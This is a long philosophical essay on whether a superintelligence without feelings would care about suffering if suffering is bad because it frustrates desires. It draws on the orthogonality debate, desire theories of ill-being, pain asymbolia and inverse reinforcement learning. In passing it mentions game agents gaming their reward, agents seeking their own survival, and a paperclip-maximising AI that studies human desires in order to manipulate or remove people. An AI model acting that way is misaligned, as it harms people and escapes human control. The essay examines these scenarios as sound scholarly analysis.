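# Would an AI that feels nothing care about suffering if suffering is bad because it frustrates desires?

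## Why would a superintelligence that feels nothing be expected to care about suffering?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI whose intellectual abilities far exceed those of any human being. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what such a system would want. Many fear that it could have goals that are worthless or terrible by human standards, and be very good at achieving them. Others argue that suffering really is bad, and that a mind much better than ours at finding truths would discover this and act on it. Their argument is harder to defend if the AI has no feelings, since it is not obvious that something that has never suffered could understand why suffering is bad. One possible answer is that suffering is bad because it frustrates the sufferer's desires, rather than because of how it feels. An AI without feelings could still learn about desires by studying the behaviour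 they produce.

### The orthogonality thesis

The standard theoretical basis for the fear is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. He claims that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. One brilliant agent on the graph only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another only wants as many paperclips as possible.

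Bostrom says "more or less" because he allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means that such combinations are logically possible, not that they are likely or that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is narrower than wisdom. He illustrates the difference with a character from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer greatly next Tuesday than feel the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still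 be a superb planner, and planning ability is what makes an AI powerful.

Bostrom's largest concession is to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or judges about them. (Stricter versions say these truths are also independent of every evaluative attitude, including desires, so they fit awkwardly with explaining the badness of suffering by desires.) He argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if such truths exist and nobody could fully comprehend them without being motivated to act on them. On his account, an agent might reason flawlessly about means and ends but lack whatever further faculty full comprehension requires, so moral realism alone doesn't refute the thesis.

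The way engineers train AI also provides some evidence for the thesis. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward that its designers specify. Engineers can train a system to become excellent at collecting more or less any reward, even a silly one. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to move in circles forever because circling earned more points than playing the game properly. Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether the very broad competence of a superintelligence could also develop from training on just any reward. If it could not, a system's abilities would constrain its goals after all.

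### The convergence argument

The optimists' case is the convergence argument: a superintelligence would discover moral truths, among them that suffering is bad, and would act on them. (It has nothing to do with what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same means, such as their own survival. That idea is mostly a reason for worry.)

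An AI capable of taking over the world would presumably know things that are learned by reasoning rather than observation, such as calculus and the fact that no bachelor is married. If there are moral truths as well, it would be odd for the AI to work out all of mathematics but fail to see that agony is bad. It would notice, as Parfit did, that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. With a little more reflection of the same sort, it would notice that it makes no difference whose pain it is either. It would then consider making paperclips a poor use of the universe.

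*Against Coercion*, published in November 2026, still uses the comparison with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who check the same correct proof will all reach the same result. The paper argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values too. It also makes the stronger claim that an AI that is a genuine moral agent would align itself with the objective values whether or not its designers wanted that. But if being a genuine moral agent includes being responsive to moral truth, the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion.

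Dung separates two versions of the argument. In one, which he finds in work by Müller and Cannon and by Peter Railton, moral reasoning is closely tied to reasoning in general. Humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so something smarter should be able to as well. Railton suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations develop together, so that removing the second would damage the first, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. Dung's summary of the paper adds an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg the striking exception. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regime had dismissed many of those scientists for being Jewish, and opposing a government that is persecuting you requires no special moral insight.

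Dung objects that this line of thought yields an AI that is good at answering "What ought I to do?" but might not care about the answer. The other version, which he takes from Häggström, tries to close that gap. It combines moral realism, the claim that moral truths are knowable, and moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. On this version, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and so would be motivated to do it.

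The argument needs both realism and internalism, and each has considerable support among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of those specialising in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism. He also denies that the conclusion follows from the premises, and his objection depends on what counts as a sincere moral judgement.

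Some recent authors focus more on what a superintelligence will probably be like than on what it must be like. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who claimed only that the separation is possible, but it could be right as a forecast. One participant in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a concept that minds naturally arrive at, describes changing position twice. Until 2012 this person thought that superhuman ability in every cognitive domain implied superhuman morality. Later they saw AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games at a superhuman level, as strong evidence that strategic ability and moral ability can exist separately. By 2026 they still thought so, but also believed that the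 most efficient way to gain strategic ability is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent, which makes it much easier to build an AI that behaves well. This view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that even people would converge. In *Convergence and Compromise*, they say it is unlikely that most people with power will come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it, even with superintelligent advisers. They think present moral agreement is weak evidence for such convergence, because much of it is about means rather than ends, and past moral progress may have been a matter of luck. Their subject is human society, so nothing follows directly about an AI, but people at least know what pain is like, unlike an AI that feels nothing.

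### What an unfeeling mind might miss

A being has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that being. A superintelligence might have no felt experience at all. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that artificial intelligence probably does not require artificial consciousness. This is a problem for the convergence argument mainly because its defenders are often hedonists, who believe that only pleasant experience is good in itself for someone and only unpleasant experience is bad in itself. *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, an older forum essay, rests its whole case on hedonism. It argues that everything people believe about the outside world could be an illusion, but a bad feeling is directly felt as bad, and no knowledge is more secure than that. It also claims that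 the boundaries between persons are illusory, so a superintelligence would have to weigh everyone's feelings alike.

But if we know the badness of pain by feeling it, a mind that feels nothing seems to have no access to it. Such a mind could have a complete description of pain, including which nerves fire, what the animal does next, and what people say and write about it. It would still lack the feeling, which according to the hedonist is what makes the rest matter. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, fully accepts this. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) imagines an immensely capable "zombie" machine that has no experiences. He says that it "can't know or care", and that it might fill the universe with bliss or misery and have no insight into the difference. Pearce is optimistic only about machines that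 feel. What he calls a full-spectrum superintelligence would feel the pains of others as its own, and he thinks it could not wantonly hurt anyone.

Hedonists have some possible replies. In the discussion under *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, its author allows that unfeeling machines could infer from living organisms and their culture that good and bad feelings exist, with about as much certainty as they have about the rest of the world. Failing that, they might conclude that there are no moral truths and see no reason to act one way or another. Through the inference, a machine would learn that feelings exist and that organisms treat some of them as bad, but whether it would also learn why they are bad is disputed. Michele Campolo avoids the problem by limiting the claim to conscious agents in an August 2025 post, *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*.

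### A reply without hedonism

The alternative is to give up hedonism and keep the optimism. On the desire view, suffering is bad because it involves a frustrated desire or a realised aversion. An aversion is a negative attitude towards something, not just the absence of a desire for it. A desire is frustrated when what is desired does not come about, whether or not the desirer knows or feels it. If this is why suffering is bad, a superintelligence may not need feelings to understand what is wrong with it.

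The desire-based reply also depends on the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains with a phone call. Suppose you have a reason to ring a friend because the call would make her happy. If what counts is that someone would be happier, the reason is agent-neutral, meaning that anyone who could make the call would share it. You would also have just as much reason to ring a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. If what counts is that she is *your* friend, the reason is agent-relative. It holds for you because of your own aims, acts or ties, and a passer-by without any such tie does not share it. An AI can't be assumed to have friends it cares about, so for the desire-based reply to apply to it, the reason to relieve suffering had better be agent-neutral.

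Nobody seems to have published this reply as a complete argument, so the version here is reconstructed from parts familiar in the literature on desire, reasons and machine learning. It begins with a woman who has a migraine and wants it to stop.

1. **Suffering is bad because it frustrates desires.** The migraine is bad for her because she wants it gone and it goes on.
2. **An AI can identify those desires without experience.** She draws the curtains, takes tablets, cancels her appointments and tells people to be quiet. From this an AI could infer what she wants, much as astronomers infer the mass of a planet that they will never visit.
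3. **The frustration that the AI identifies is the kind that matters.** A thermostat in a room with an open window also keeps failing to bring about the temperature that it is set for, and hardly anyone pities it. What the AI detects in the woman must be more than that.
4. **The frustration gives everyone a reason, not only the sufferer.** She obviously has a reason to want the migraine gone. The AI must have one too, although the headache is not its own and it may want nothing for her.
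5. **A superintelligence that knew this would be moved.** It would not simply file the fact away with everything else it knows about migraines.
6. **Acting on it would reduce suffering.** An AI that set out to deal with frustrated desires would have to end up relieving her pain, and not doing something else that also counts as dealing with them.

The first three steps are about what is bad about suffering and whether a mind without experience can understand it. The fourth, that her frustration gives everyone a reason to help, is about neither understanding nor motivation, since an AI could in principle accept that it has a reason to help and still do nothing. Only the fifth is about motivation. The last is about results, and it could fail even for an AI that understood everything and meant well.

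The orthogonality thesis challenges the fifth step most, and explaining the badness of suffering by desires instead of feelings does not obviously help there. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have excellent reasons to learn what people desire, because it would need to know this to predict them, bargain with them and, if necessary, remove them.

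## What does it mean to say that suffering is bad because a desire is frustrated?

The desire-based reply starts from the claim that the woman's migraine is bad because she wants it gone. That claim could be meant to explain what makes the migraine unpleasant, what makes it bad for her, or what makes anyone's life go badly in any respect. A philosopher can use desire to answer one of these questions and not the others.

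### Unpleasant, bad for her, and bad in general

*Why Take Painkillers?* (Bain 2017) describes a popular account of unpleasantness called the second-order desire view, which distinguishes being in pain from the pain's being unpleasant. On this view, a pain is an experience that represents part of the body as damaged. It is unpleasant if the person has an intrinsic desire for it not to occur, meaning that they want to be without it for its own sake and not only because, say, it keeps them from working. The desire is "second-order" because it is about the person's own mental state. David Armstrong and George Pitcher held early versions of the view, and Chris Heathwood and Michael Brady have defended it more recently.

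The view's main attraction is that it explains what unpleasant experiences have in common. A headache, a burn and a bout of nausea feel very different, and many philosophers have failed to find a quality that all such experiences share. Perhaps they share only that the people who have them want them to stop. Hawkins, in *Subjectivists Should Say*, thinks these philosophers gave up too soon. Seeing red and seeing blue are also very different, but both are visual experiences, and "feels bad" could be a similarly broad category.

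Even if the second-order desire view is true, it doesn't settle why the headache is bad for the woman. In a 2001 paper that Sobel (2005) criticises in *Pain for Objectivists*, Derek Parfit held that our dislikes make sensations painful, but also that desires never give anyone a reason for anything. Hedonists could accept the view too, since it is only about what makes an experience unpleasant and leaves open what else, if anything, is bad for people. L. W. Sumner, by contrast, as Hawkins reads him, allows that pains share a distinctive felt quality but thinks they are bad only for people who dislike them.

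Someone who thinks pain is bad because it frustrates a desire need not explain every misfortune that way. Sobel and Steven Wall have sketched a theory on which mint ice cream is good for you simply because you like it, while other things are good or bad for you whatever you think of them. On a similar theory, pain could be bad for you simply because you dislike it, while losing a friend would be bad for you whatever you thought of it. But if frustrated desire is the only thing that is bad for anyone, then whatever is bad about pain must also come from frustrated desire. Hawkins describes a theory close to this but with an exception for pain, on which a person's attitudes explain everything else that is good or bad for them.

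The reply about AI depends only on the claim about why suffering is bad for the sufferer. An AI could accept that claim and also believe that ignorance is bad for people who are happy to be ignorant.

### Frustrated desires and realised aversions

Desire theorists disagree about what is bad for a person. Shelly Kagan complained in 2014 that philosophers had written far more about what makes a life go well than about what makes it go badly. Most desire theorists had assumed that if getting what you want is good for you, not getting it is bad for you. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, calls this the Frustration View and compares it with the Aversion View, on which getting what you are averse to is bad for you.

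The Frustration View and the Aversion View are easy to confuse. Let D(O) mean that someone desires O, A(O) that they are averse to O, and ~O that O is not the case. On both views, D(O) & O is good for the person. On the Frustration View, the one corresponding bad is D(O) & ~O, desiring something that is not the case. On the Aversion View, it is A(O) & O, being averse to something that is the case.

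Kagan doubted that a frustrated desire is bad in its own right, rather than merely less good than a satisfied one. Some lives are worse than neutral, so a theory of well-being has to include some things that are bad in their own right, which Kagan calls robust bads. Pain is one, but the absence of pleasure is not, since a person in dreamless sleep is missing every pleasure without being badly off. A frustrated desire looks more like the absence of pleasure. Someone who wants X and doesn't get it has missed an improvement in their well-being, but that doesn't by itself make them worse off than neutral. In a passage Kelley quotes in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, Kagan adds that someone who gets X but never wanted it also misses an improvement, and hardly anyone would say that this person has been harmed.

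Heathwood answers by comparing two overcast days. On the first you don't care whether it is sunny, and on the second you want it to be sunny. The first day is neutral as far as the weather goes, because it contains no satisfied or frustrated desire. The second day seems worse. Anything worse than neutral must contain a robust bad, and the frustrated desire is an obvious candidate. A hedonist will suspect that the second day seems worse only because we imagine being disappointed. Heathwood's argument is addressed to people who already think that satisfying desires is good in itself, and it has much less force for anyone else. Kelley replies to Kagan in a different way, arguing that once you desire something, it matters to you whether it happens, and that this is a relevant difference between you and someone who is indifferent.

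Heathwood defends the Frustration View against Kagan but ends up rejecting it, mainly because of an argument about very simple minds. An animal might be able to perceive what is in front of it but unable to think about anything that is not the case. If it tastes something foul, it is averse to the taste but can't want the taste to be absent, because it can't think about the absence. None of its desires is frustrated, yet the taste is surely bad for it. The argument depends on using "desire" to mean attitudinal desire, which involves finding something attractive. If a desire is only a disposition to act, an animal that is disposed to spit out the food already wants the taste gone, and the Frustration and Aversion Views are equivalent.

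Heathwood settles on the Aversion View, on which getting what you are averse to is bad in itself but missing what you want is not, though he says the case is not closed. He imagines a train passenger who hears a rumour that the company is giving away free beer. The passenger would love a beer, but isn't disappointed when the rumour turns out to be false. Heathwood is at first inclined to think that wanting the beer and going without it is still slightly bad for the passenger. But he also dislikes feeling the tag in his shirt on his neck, and when he can't feel it, he seems no better off than if he didn't care about it. If avoiding what you are averse to is not good in itself, it would be odd if missing what you want were bad in itself. Treating both frustrated desires and realised aversions as bad also risks counting the same misfortune twice, since a person who wants sun and hates cloud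 does not suffer two separate harms when it is cloudy.

Kelley reaches the same conclusion from a general principle, the dissonance constraint, on which nothing can be bad in itself for you unless you have a negative attitude towards it. Many people become desire theorists because they believe that nothing can be good for you if you are indifferent to it, and Kelley thinks they should accept the matching principle about what is bad. The Frustration View violates that principle, because a person can want something without minding its absence.

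### A toothache in numbers

Suppose Clara has a toothache for an evening. On a scale from 0 to 10, its unpleasantness is 6, but her aversion to it has strength 8 because she hates toothache more than most people do. Her desire for it not to be happening also has strength 8. She would like to be at a free concert in the park, with strength 3, but she doesn't mind missing it.

A hedonist will count Clara's evening as −6, subtracting nothing for the missed concert because missing a pleasure is only the absence of something good. On the Frustration View, the toothache contributes −8 and missing the concert −3, for a total of −11. On the Aversion View, the total is −8, because she isn't averse to missing the concert. If frustrated desires and realised aversions were equally bad, the toothache alone would count as −16, which is the double counting that worries Heathwood.

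In another case, an animal has the same toothache and is averse to it but cannot think of its absence. In the last case, Clara's tooth feels exactly as bad as before, but she is not averse to the feeling and has no desire for it to stop.

| | Hedonism | Frustration View | Aversion View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's toothache | −6 | −8 | −8 |
| Clara's toothache and the missed concert | −6 | −11 | −8 |
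| The same toothache in the animal | −6 | 0 | −8 |
| The same bad feeling in Clara, without aversion or desire | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The hedonist's numbers measure how bad the toothache feels and the others measure the strength of attitudes, so only numbers in the same column can be compared. Only the case in which Clara doesn't mind the bad feeling separates hedonism from both versions of the desire view. But anyone who accepts the second-order desire view of unpleasantness will say that this case is impossible, because on that view a sensation that Clara doesn't want to be rid of is not unpleasant. Even a hedonist should then count it as 0.

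### Patients whose pain does not bother them

Real patients with pain asymbolia, a rare disorder caused by brain damage, seem to resemble the Clara who doesn't mind. Hawkins describes the disorder, drawing on Nikola Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007). When someone pricks or burns these patients, they can tell from the sensation alone exactly where it is happening and whether it is getting stronger. They call the feeling sharp, dull, stinging or burning, as anyone else would. But they don't pull away, tense up or grimace, and they often smile or even laugh.

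According to Bain, morphine sometimes removes the unpleasantness of a pain but not the pain itself. Surgeons have also treated chronic pain with lobotomy, which damages part of the frontal lobes. Patients said afterwards that they still had the "little" pain but that the "big" pain, the anguish, was gone. Philosophers often cite these patients as people who feel pain and don't mind it at all. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, warns that this misreports the findings, because it is not clear that the patients were completely indifferent. Bain notes that they still complained loudly about pinpricks and mild burns. He suggests that the operation removed the anxiety that pain normally causes, but not its unpleasantness. If so, these cases provide little evidence about unpleasantness either way.

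The philosopher Hare (1964), who had no brain damage, reported something similar in *Pain and evil*. He thought he had felt the bare sensation of pain without disliking it. Because he may not have been paying much attention to it, he framed the question as whether a person can fail to dislike a pain to which he gives his full attention.

Asymbolia is good evidence that the sensation of pain, including its location and its sharp or burning character, is not bad in itself. It would be strange to insist that the sensation harms a person who laughs at it. Desire theorists can explain this easily. On their view, the sensation stops being bad when the person is no longer averse to it, even though they still feel it.

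Hedonists can also explain asymbolia. Hawkins thinks that these patients have lost the unpleasantness of pain as well as the aversion to it, and that they still call what they feel pain because they remember similar sensations that hurt. To decide between the two explanations, we would need a patient whose pain felt as bad as ever but who was not averse to it, and asymbolia doesn't provide such a case.

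Asymbolia may not be mainly about pain. Bain reports in *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness* that patients also fail to react to dangers that cause them no pain, such as a spoken threat or something they can see coming towards them. Colin Klein's explanation is that they have lost a basic kind of care for their own bodies. Bain builds on this with his own theory, evaluativism, on which a pain is unpleasant if it represents damage to the body as bad for you. He argues that an experience can't do this if you don't care about your body. This might encourage a desire theorist, since caring about something is at least close to having desires about it. But on Bain's theory, caring is only a condition for the pain to be unpleasant, and the unpleasantness itself is part of how the pain feels.

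Kahane mentions a patient with the opposite condition. After a different kind of brain injury, this man reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He wanted to avoid it but could not say anything more about its quality, location or intensity. Kahane thinks the man felt dislike without a pain sensation to dislike. A desire theorist could answer that the man was averse to a sensation too vague to describe, and it is hard to tell from a single patient who is right.

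### Do we want pain to stop because it is bad?

In nearly all of these cases, a pain's badness and the wish for it to stop come and go together, so we can't use the cases to determine which explains the other. The philosopher Thomas Nagel is a well-known defender of the view that the badness explains the wish. Hookom, in *But What Kind of Badness?*, reads him as holding that pain is objectively bad in itself, under all conditions. Hookom disagrees, partly because of the pain of grief, and thinks it more plausible that pain is bad only if someone desires to be without it. If Nagel is right, the woman with the migraine wants it to stop because it is bad. An AI that discovered her desire would then have found good evidence that something is bad for her, but not what makes it bad.

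#### Bain on painkillers

Bain asks what justifies taking a painkiller, as opposed to what moves people to take one. The obvious answer is that unpleasant pain is bad for the person who has it, and Bain argues that it is bad even apart from its effects. He imagines Stan, who is about to die painlessly after a long and happy life. Stan is walking barefoot on a beach, waiting for the last moment of the sunset. In one version, he treads on a sharp stone, and the brief pain distracts him so that he misses that moment. In another, a rustle in the bushes distracts him instead. The stone does him no damage, and neither event upsets him. Bain thinks the version with the stone is still slightly worse for Stan, and that only the unpleasantness of the pain can explain why.

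Bain raises two objections to the view that suffering is bad because it frustrates a desire. Suppose your mother is ill and you want her to be well. A desire theorist could say that the combination of her illness and your desire is bad for you. But then you could solve the problem by taking a pill that stops you caring whether she is ill, and Bain doubts that this gives anyone a reason to take it. His second objection concerns pain. Pain seems to be bad because of how it feels, but a frustrated desire is not a feeling, and a person's desires can be frustrated while they are unconscious.

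The desire theorist could say instead that the thing you don't want is bad for you, and that it is bad because you don't want it. On the second-order desire view of pain, that thing would be the sensation. Bain replies that people in agony don't particularly want to be rid of the sensation. They get what they want if morphine stops the sensation from hurting without removing it, but not if a doctor replaces the pain with an equally unpleasant itch. So they want to be rid of the unpleasantness. The second-order desire view can't easily accommodate this, because unpleasantness would then consist in a desire for that very unpleasantness to stop.

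Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by saying that the desire is about the body, so a pain in your foot is unpleasant because you want your foot not to be damaged. Bain's counterexample is a pain caused by a nerve disorder when nothing is wrong with the foot. The desire for an undamaged foot is satisfied, but the pain is just as bad. Saying that the desire *seems* frustrated does not solve this. Bain imagines a woman called Linda who hates looking at parallel lines of unequal length. She is looking at an optical illusion in which equal lines look unequal, and she knows that it is an illusion. Her desire seems frustrated in the same sense, but she may be perfectly all right.

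A desire theorist could also explain unpleasantness in some other way and use desire only to explain why it is bad. This avoids circularity because the desire for the feeling to stop is not what makes it unpleasant. Bain objects by describing Coolman, who has an intensely unpleasant pain and is indifferent to its unpleasantness, and Strangelove, who has one and wants it to be unpleasant. The desire theorist has to say that Coolman's pain is not bad for him at all and that Strangelove's is good for her. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye suggest that people like this would seem defective to us because properly functioning minds develop a desire to be free of unpleasantness. That might explain why we think something is wrong with Coolman, but it doesn't make his pain bad for him.

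Desire theorists can answer some of these objections. The pill is a poor analogy because your mother has a stake in getting well apart from your desires, which a migraine lacks. A drug that removed your aversion to the sensation but not the sensation itself would be a good painkiller. They can also say that a person in agony is averse to this particular sensation as it now feels and would be equally averse to the itch, which explains why swapping one for the other doesn't help. And if they accept the second-order desire view, they can deny that Coolman is possible. But many people can easily imagine a terrible feeling that someone has stopped fighting, and they will want a reason to believe that it couldn't have been terrible.

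#### Kahane and Sobel on disliked pain

Kahane agrees with desire theorists that pain is bad only when the person dislikes it, but thinks this doesn't support their view. Desire theorists say the sensation is bad because the person wants it to stop. Kahane says the whole state of having the sensation and disliking it, which he calls suffering, is bad in itself, whatever we desire. His view explains why everyone has a reason to avoid future pain, including Parfit's man who doesn't care now about the pain he will feel next Tuesday. If the badness came from desire, it would be hard to criticise him.

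Kahane admits it is odd that the sensation and the negative attitude are so terrible together when neither is bad by itself. He answers that the dislike is itself felt, and that suffering is bad because of how it feels to have a sensation and dislike it. He argues that if your total experience were exactly what it is in agony, you could not in fact be having a wonderful time. He also points out that people are sometimes wrong about what they want but hardly ever wrong about whether they are suffering, which would be surprising if suffering depended on desires they might not feel.

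Sobel's earlier paper does not discuss Kahane, but one of its arguments applies to him. The paper's targets include T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that a pleasant experience consists of a sensation and a desire for it. He holds that the desire changes what the experience is like, and that the quality of the resulting experience gives us our reason to seek it. In the case of pain, P1 is the original sensation and P2 is the sensation as it feels once dislike has changed it. We can then ask whether a person has to dislike P2 for it to be bad.

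If so, two people could both be in P2 and only the one who dislikes it would have a reason to escape. The feeling is the same in both, so the dislike must be doing the work after all. If not, P2 is bad even for someone who doesn't mind it, and then it is unclear why the theory needed to mention dislike in the first place. Sobel also asks what mistake a person would be making if they didn't mind a feeling that the rest of us hate. We don't think that people who dislike chocolate are making one. (Sharon Street has used a similar dilemma about pain against moral realism.)

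Kahane could answer that nobody can be in P2 without disliking it, because felt dislike is part of what P2 is. Sobel would find it surprising if any feeling had to be disliked, but this is less surprising for agony than it would be for the taste of chocolate. His stated topic is what he calls matters of mere taste, such as which ice cream to eat, and he concludes only that nobody has yet explained our reasons in such matters without appealing to desire. Parfit had objected that desire theories are "built on sand", since they derive all our reasons from desires that we have no reason to have. Sobel accepts this description but thinks that such desires can still give us reasons. That is plausible for choosing ice cream, but Parfit was concerned with the difference between mild pain and agony.

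#### Hawkins's compromise

Hawkins thinks that pain is bad because of how it feels, unless the person likes it. She starts from newborn babies, whose pain is obviously bad for them. Babies begin to develop concepts at about three months, and Hawkins doubts that before then they have the sort of attitudes that could make things good or bad for them. Such an attitude is a general orientation towards something, which disposes a person to think about it and respond to it favourably or unfavourably. If newborns have no such attitudes, their pain must be bad because of how it feels.

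Adults, however, sometimes enjoy pain, for example when they eat very spicy food or push at a loose tooth. Hawkins borrows a case from Bradford's *The badness of pain* (2020), in which a deep-tissue massage hurts more and more over an hour while the client goes on enjoying it just as much. If the enjoyment merely outweighed the badness of the pain, the massage would get steadily worse for the client. Hawkins and Bradford both think it doesn't, so the enjoyment must cancel the badness. Bradford concludes only that enjoyed pain is not bad. Hawkins thinks it can be good, and so seems committed to agreeing with the desire theorist about Strangelove.

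Heathwood and Hawkins draw opposite conclusions about very similar minds. Heathwood's simple animal is averse to a taste although it has no thoughts about the taste's absence, so he could likewise say that a newborn is averse to colic. Hawkins thinks this notion of aversion is too minimal. In her view, the idea that our attitudes make things good or bad for us is plausible because we have in mind the sophisticated attitudes of adults, which reflect a person's own point of view. If a baby's aversion consists only of a bad feeling and a tendency to cry, the bad feeling seems enough to explain why colic is bad for the baby.

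### What the first step can still claim

If the second-order desire view and the Aversion View are both correct, the first step of the reply about AI is true, provided that "frustrates desires" includes realised aversions. The woman's migraine would then be both unpleasant and bad for her because she is averse to it, and an AI that understood her aversion would understand what is bad about the migraine. But Heathwood believes that the desires and aversions that matter for well-being are attitudinal ones, which involve *feeling* attracted or repelled. On his version of the theory, an AI without feelings would have to recognise a kind of aversion it has never had.

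If Nagel, Bain or Kahane is right, the first step is false. Her aversion would still be an excellent sign that she is suffering, and an AI could use such signs to find most of the suffering in the world. But, as it would if hedonism were true, the AI would know what is bad about suffering only the way a person blind from birth knows what is special about a sunset.

On Hawkins's view, the AI would understand why the massage is not bad for the client who enjoys it, but not why the migraine is bad for the woman or why colic is bad for a baby. An AI that accepted the first step and looked only for frustrated desires might overlook babies' suffering altogether.

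We could avoid much of this dispute by starting from the weaker claim that satisfying desires is *one* of the things that are good for people. Many philosophers who are not desire theorists accept this, and Heathwood's arguments about ill-being are meant for them as well. They could say that the migraine is bad for the woman partly because of how it feels and partly because she is averse to it. An AI that grasped only her aversion would miss something, perhaps the most important thing, but it would understand one way in which the migraine really is bad for her.

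## Can an AI work out from behaviour which desires are being frustrated?

The desire-based reply also depends on the AI being able to find out what the sufferer wants. If nobody could know about a desire without feeling it, the desire view would help an unfeeling AI no more than hedonism does. But people routinely infer each other's desires from behaviour, and economists and computer scientists have mathematical methods for doing the same. These methods work well enough to recommend driving routes, but they all depend on assumptions about how desires lead to actions, and behaviour alone doesn't show which assumptions are right.

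### From choices to desires

Economists call the oldest method revealed preference. If you buy tea when you could have had coffee for the same price, an economist concludes that you prefer tea. This assumes that you pick what you prefer, which isn't always true. For example, someone who misses a train because they stopped to tie a shoelace did not want to miss it.

Much of what people do only makes sense as part of a longer plan. The woman with the migraine cancels an appointment in the morning so that she can lie in a dark room in the afternoon. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem of inferring goals from this kind of behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts from the behaviour and has to work out the reward. The paper assumes that the behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other behaviour would have collected more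 reward.

Researchers now usually allow for mistakes. In a common model, an agent takes better-rewarded actions with higher probability:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The sum runs over every available action b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. σ measures how erratic the agent is. If σ is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and if σ is very large, it chooses almost at random. An AI can search for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable.

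Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists arrived at the same formula independently and interpret it differently. In the economists' models, people always do what is best for them and seem erratic only because an observer can't see everything they take into account.

Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. The inference did not depend on the system having any experience of being stuck in traffic. Using these inferred preferences to recommend routes improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

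### A patient who keeps pressing a button

Suppose a hospital patient has a pump that releases a painkiller when she presses a button. On a scale from 0 to 10, her pain will be 8 if she waits and 3 if she presses. She presses 92 percent of the time. The obvious explanation is that she is averse to pain. If we set her reward at −8 for waiting and −3 for pressing, and σ at 2, the formula gives this rate: exp(−1.5) / (exp(−1.5) + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.92.

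Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour always has more than one explanation. They divide an explanation into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and so includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces what the person does. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

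Two other explanations for the patient's behaviour are that she loves pain but is perversely bad at getting what she wants, and that she doesn't care about pain and presses out of habit.

| | Reward for pressing | Reward for waiting | How she chooses | Chance that she presses | If the pump runs dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to pain and sensible | −3 | −8 | Favours the higher reward | 92% | She suffers |
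| Fond of pain and perverse | +3 | +8 | Favours the lower reward | 92% | She gets what she wants |
| Indifferent, with a habit | 0 | 0 | Presses 92% of the time anyway | 92% | Nothing she cares about changes |

An AI trying to satisfy her desires should refill the pump if she is averse to pain and remove it if she is fond of pain. It has no safe option either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if the AI assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible amount.

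Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. To turn the sensible patient into the perverse one, a programmer only has to add two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner. The indifferent patient is at least as easy to describe, since the program only needs a list of what she does and a reward of zero. Any explanation that predicts her behaviour already contains enough information to produce that list, so none can be much shorter. (This assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could always invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the explanation they like best.)

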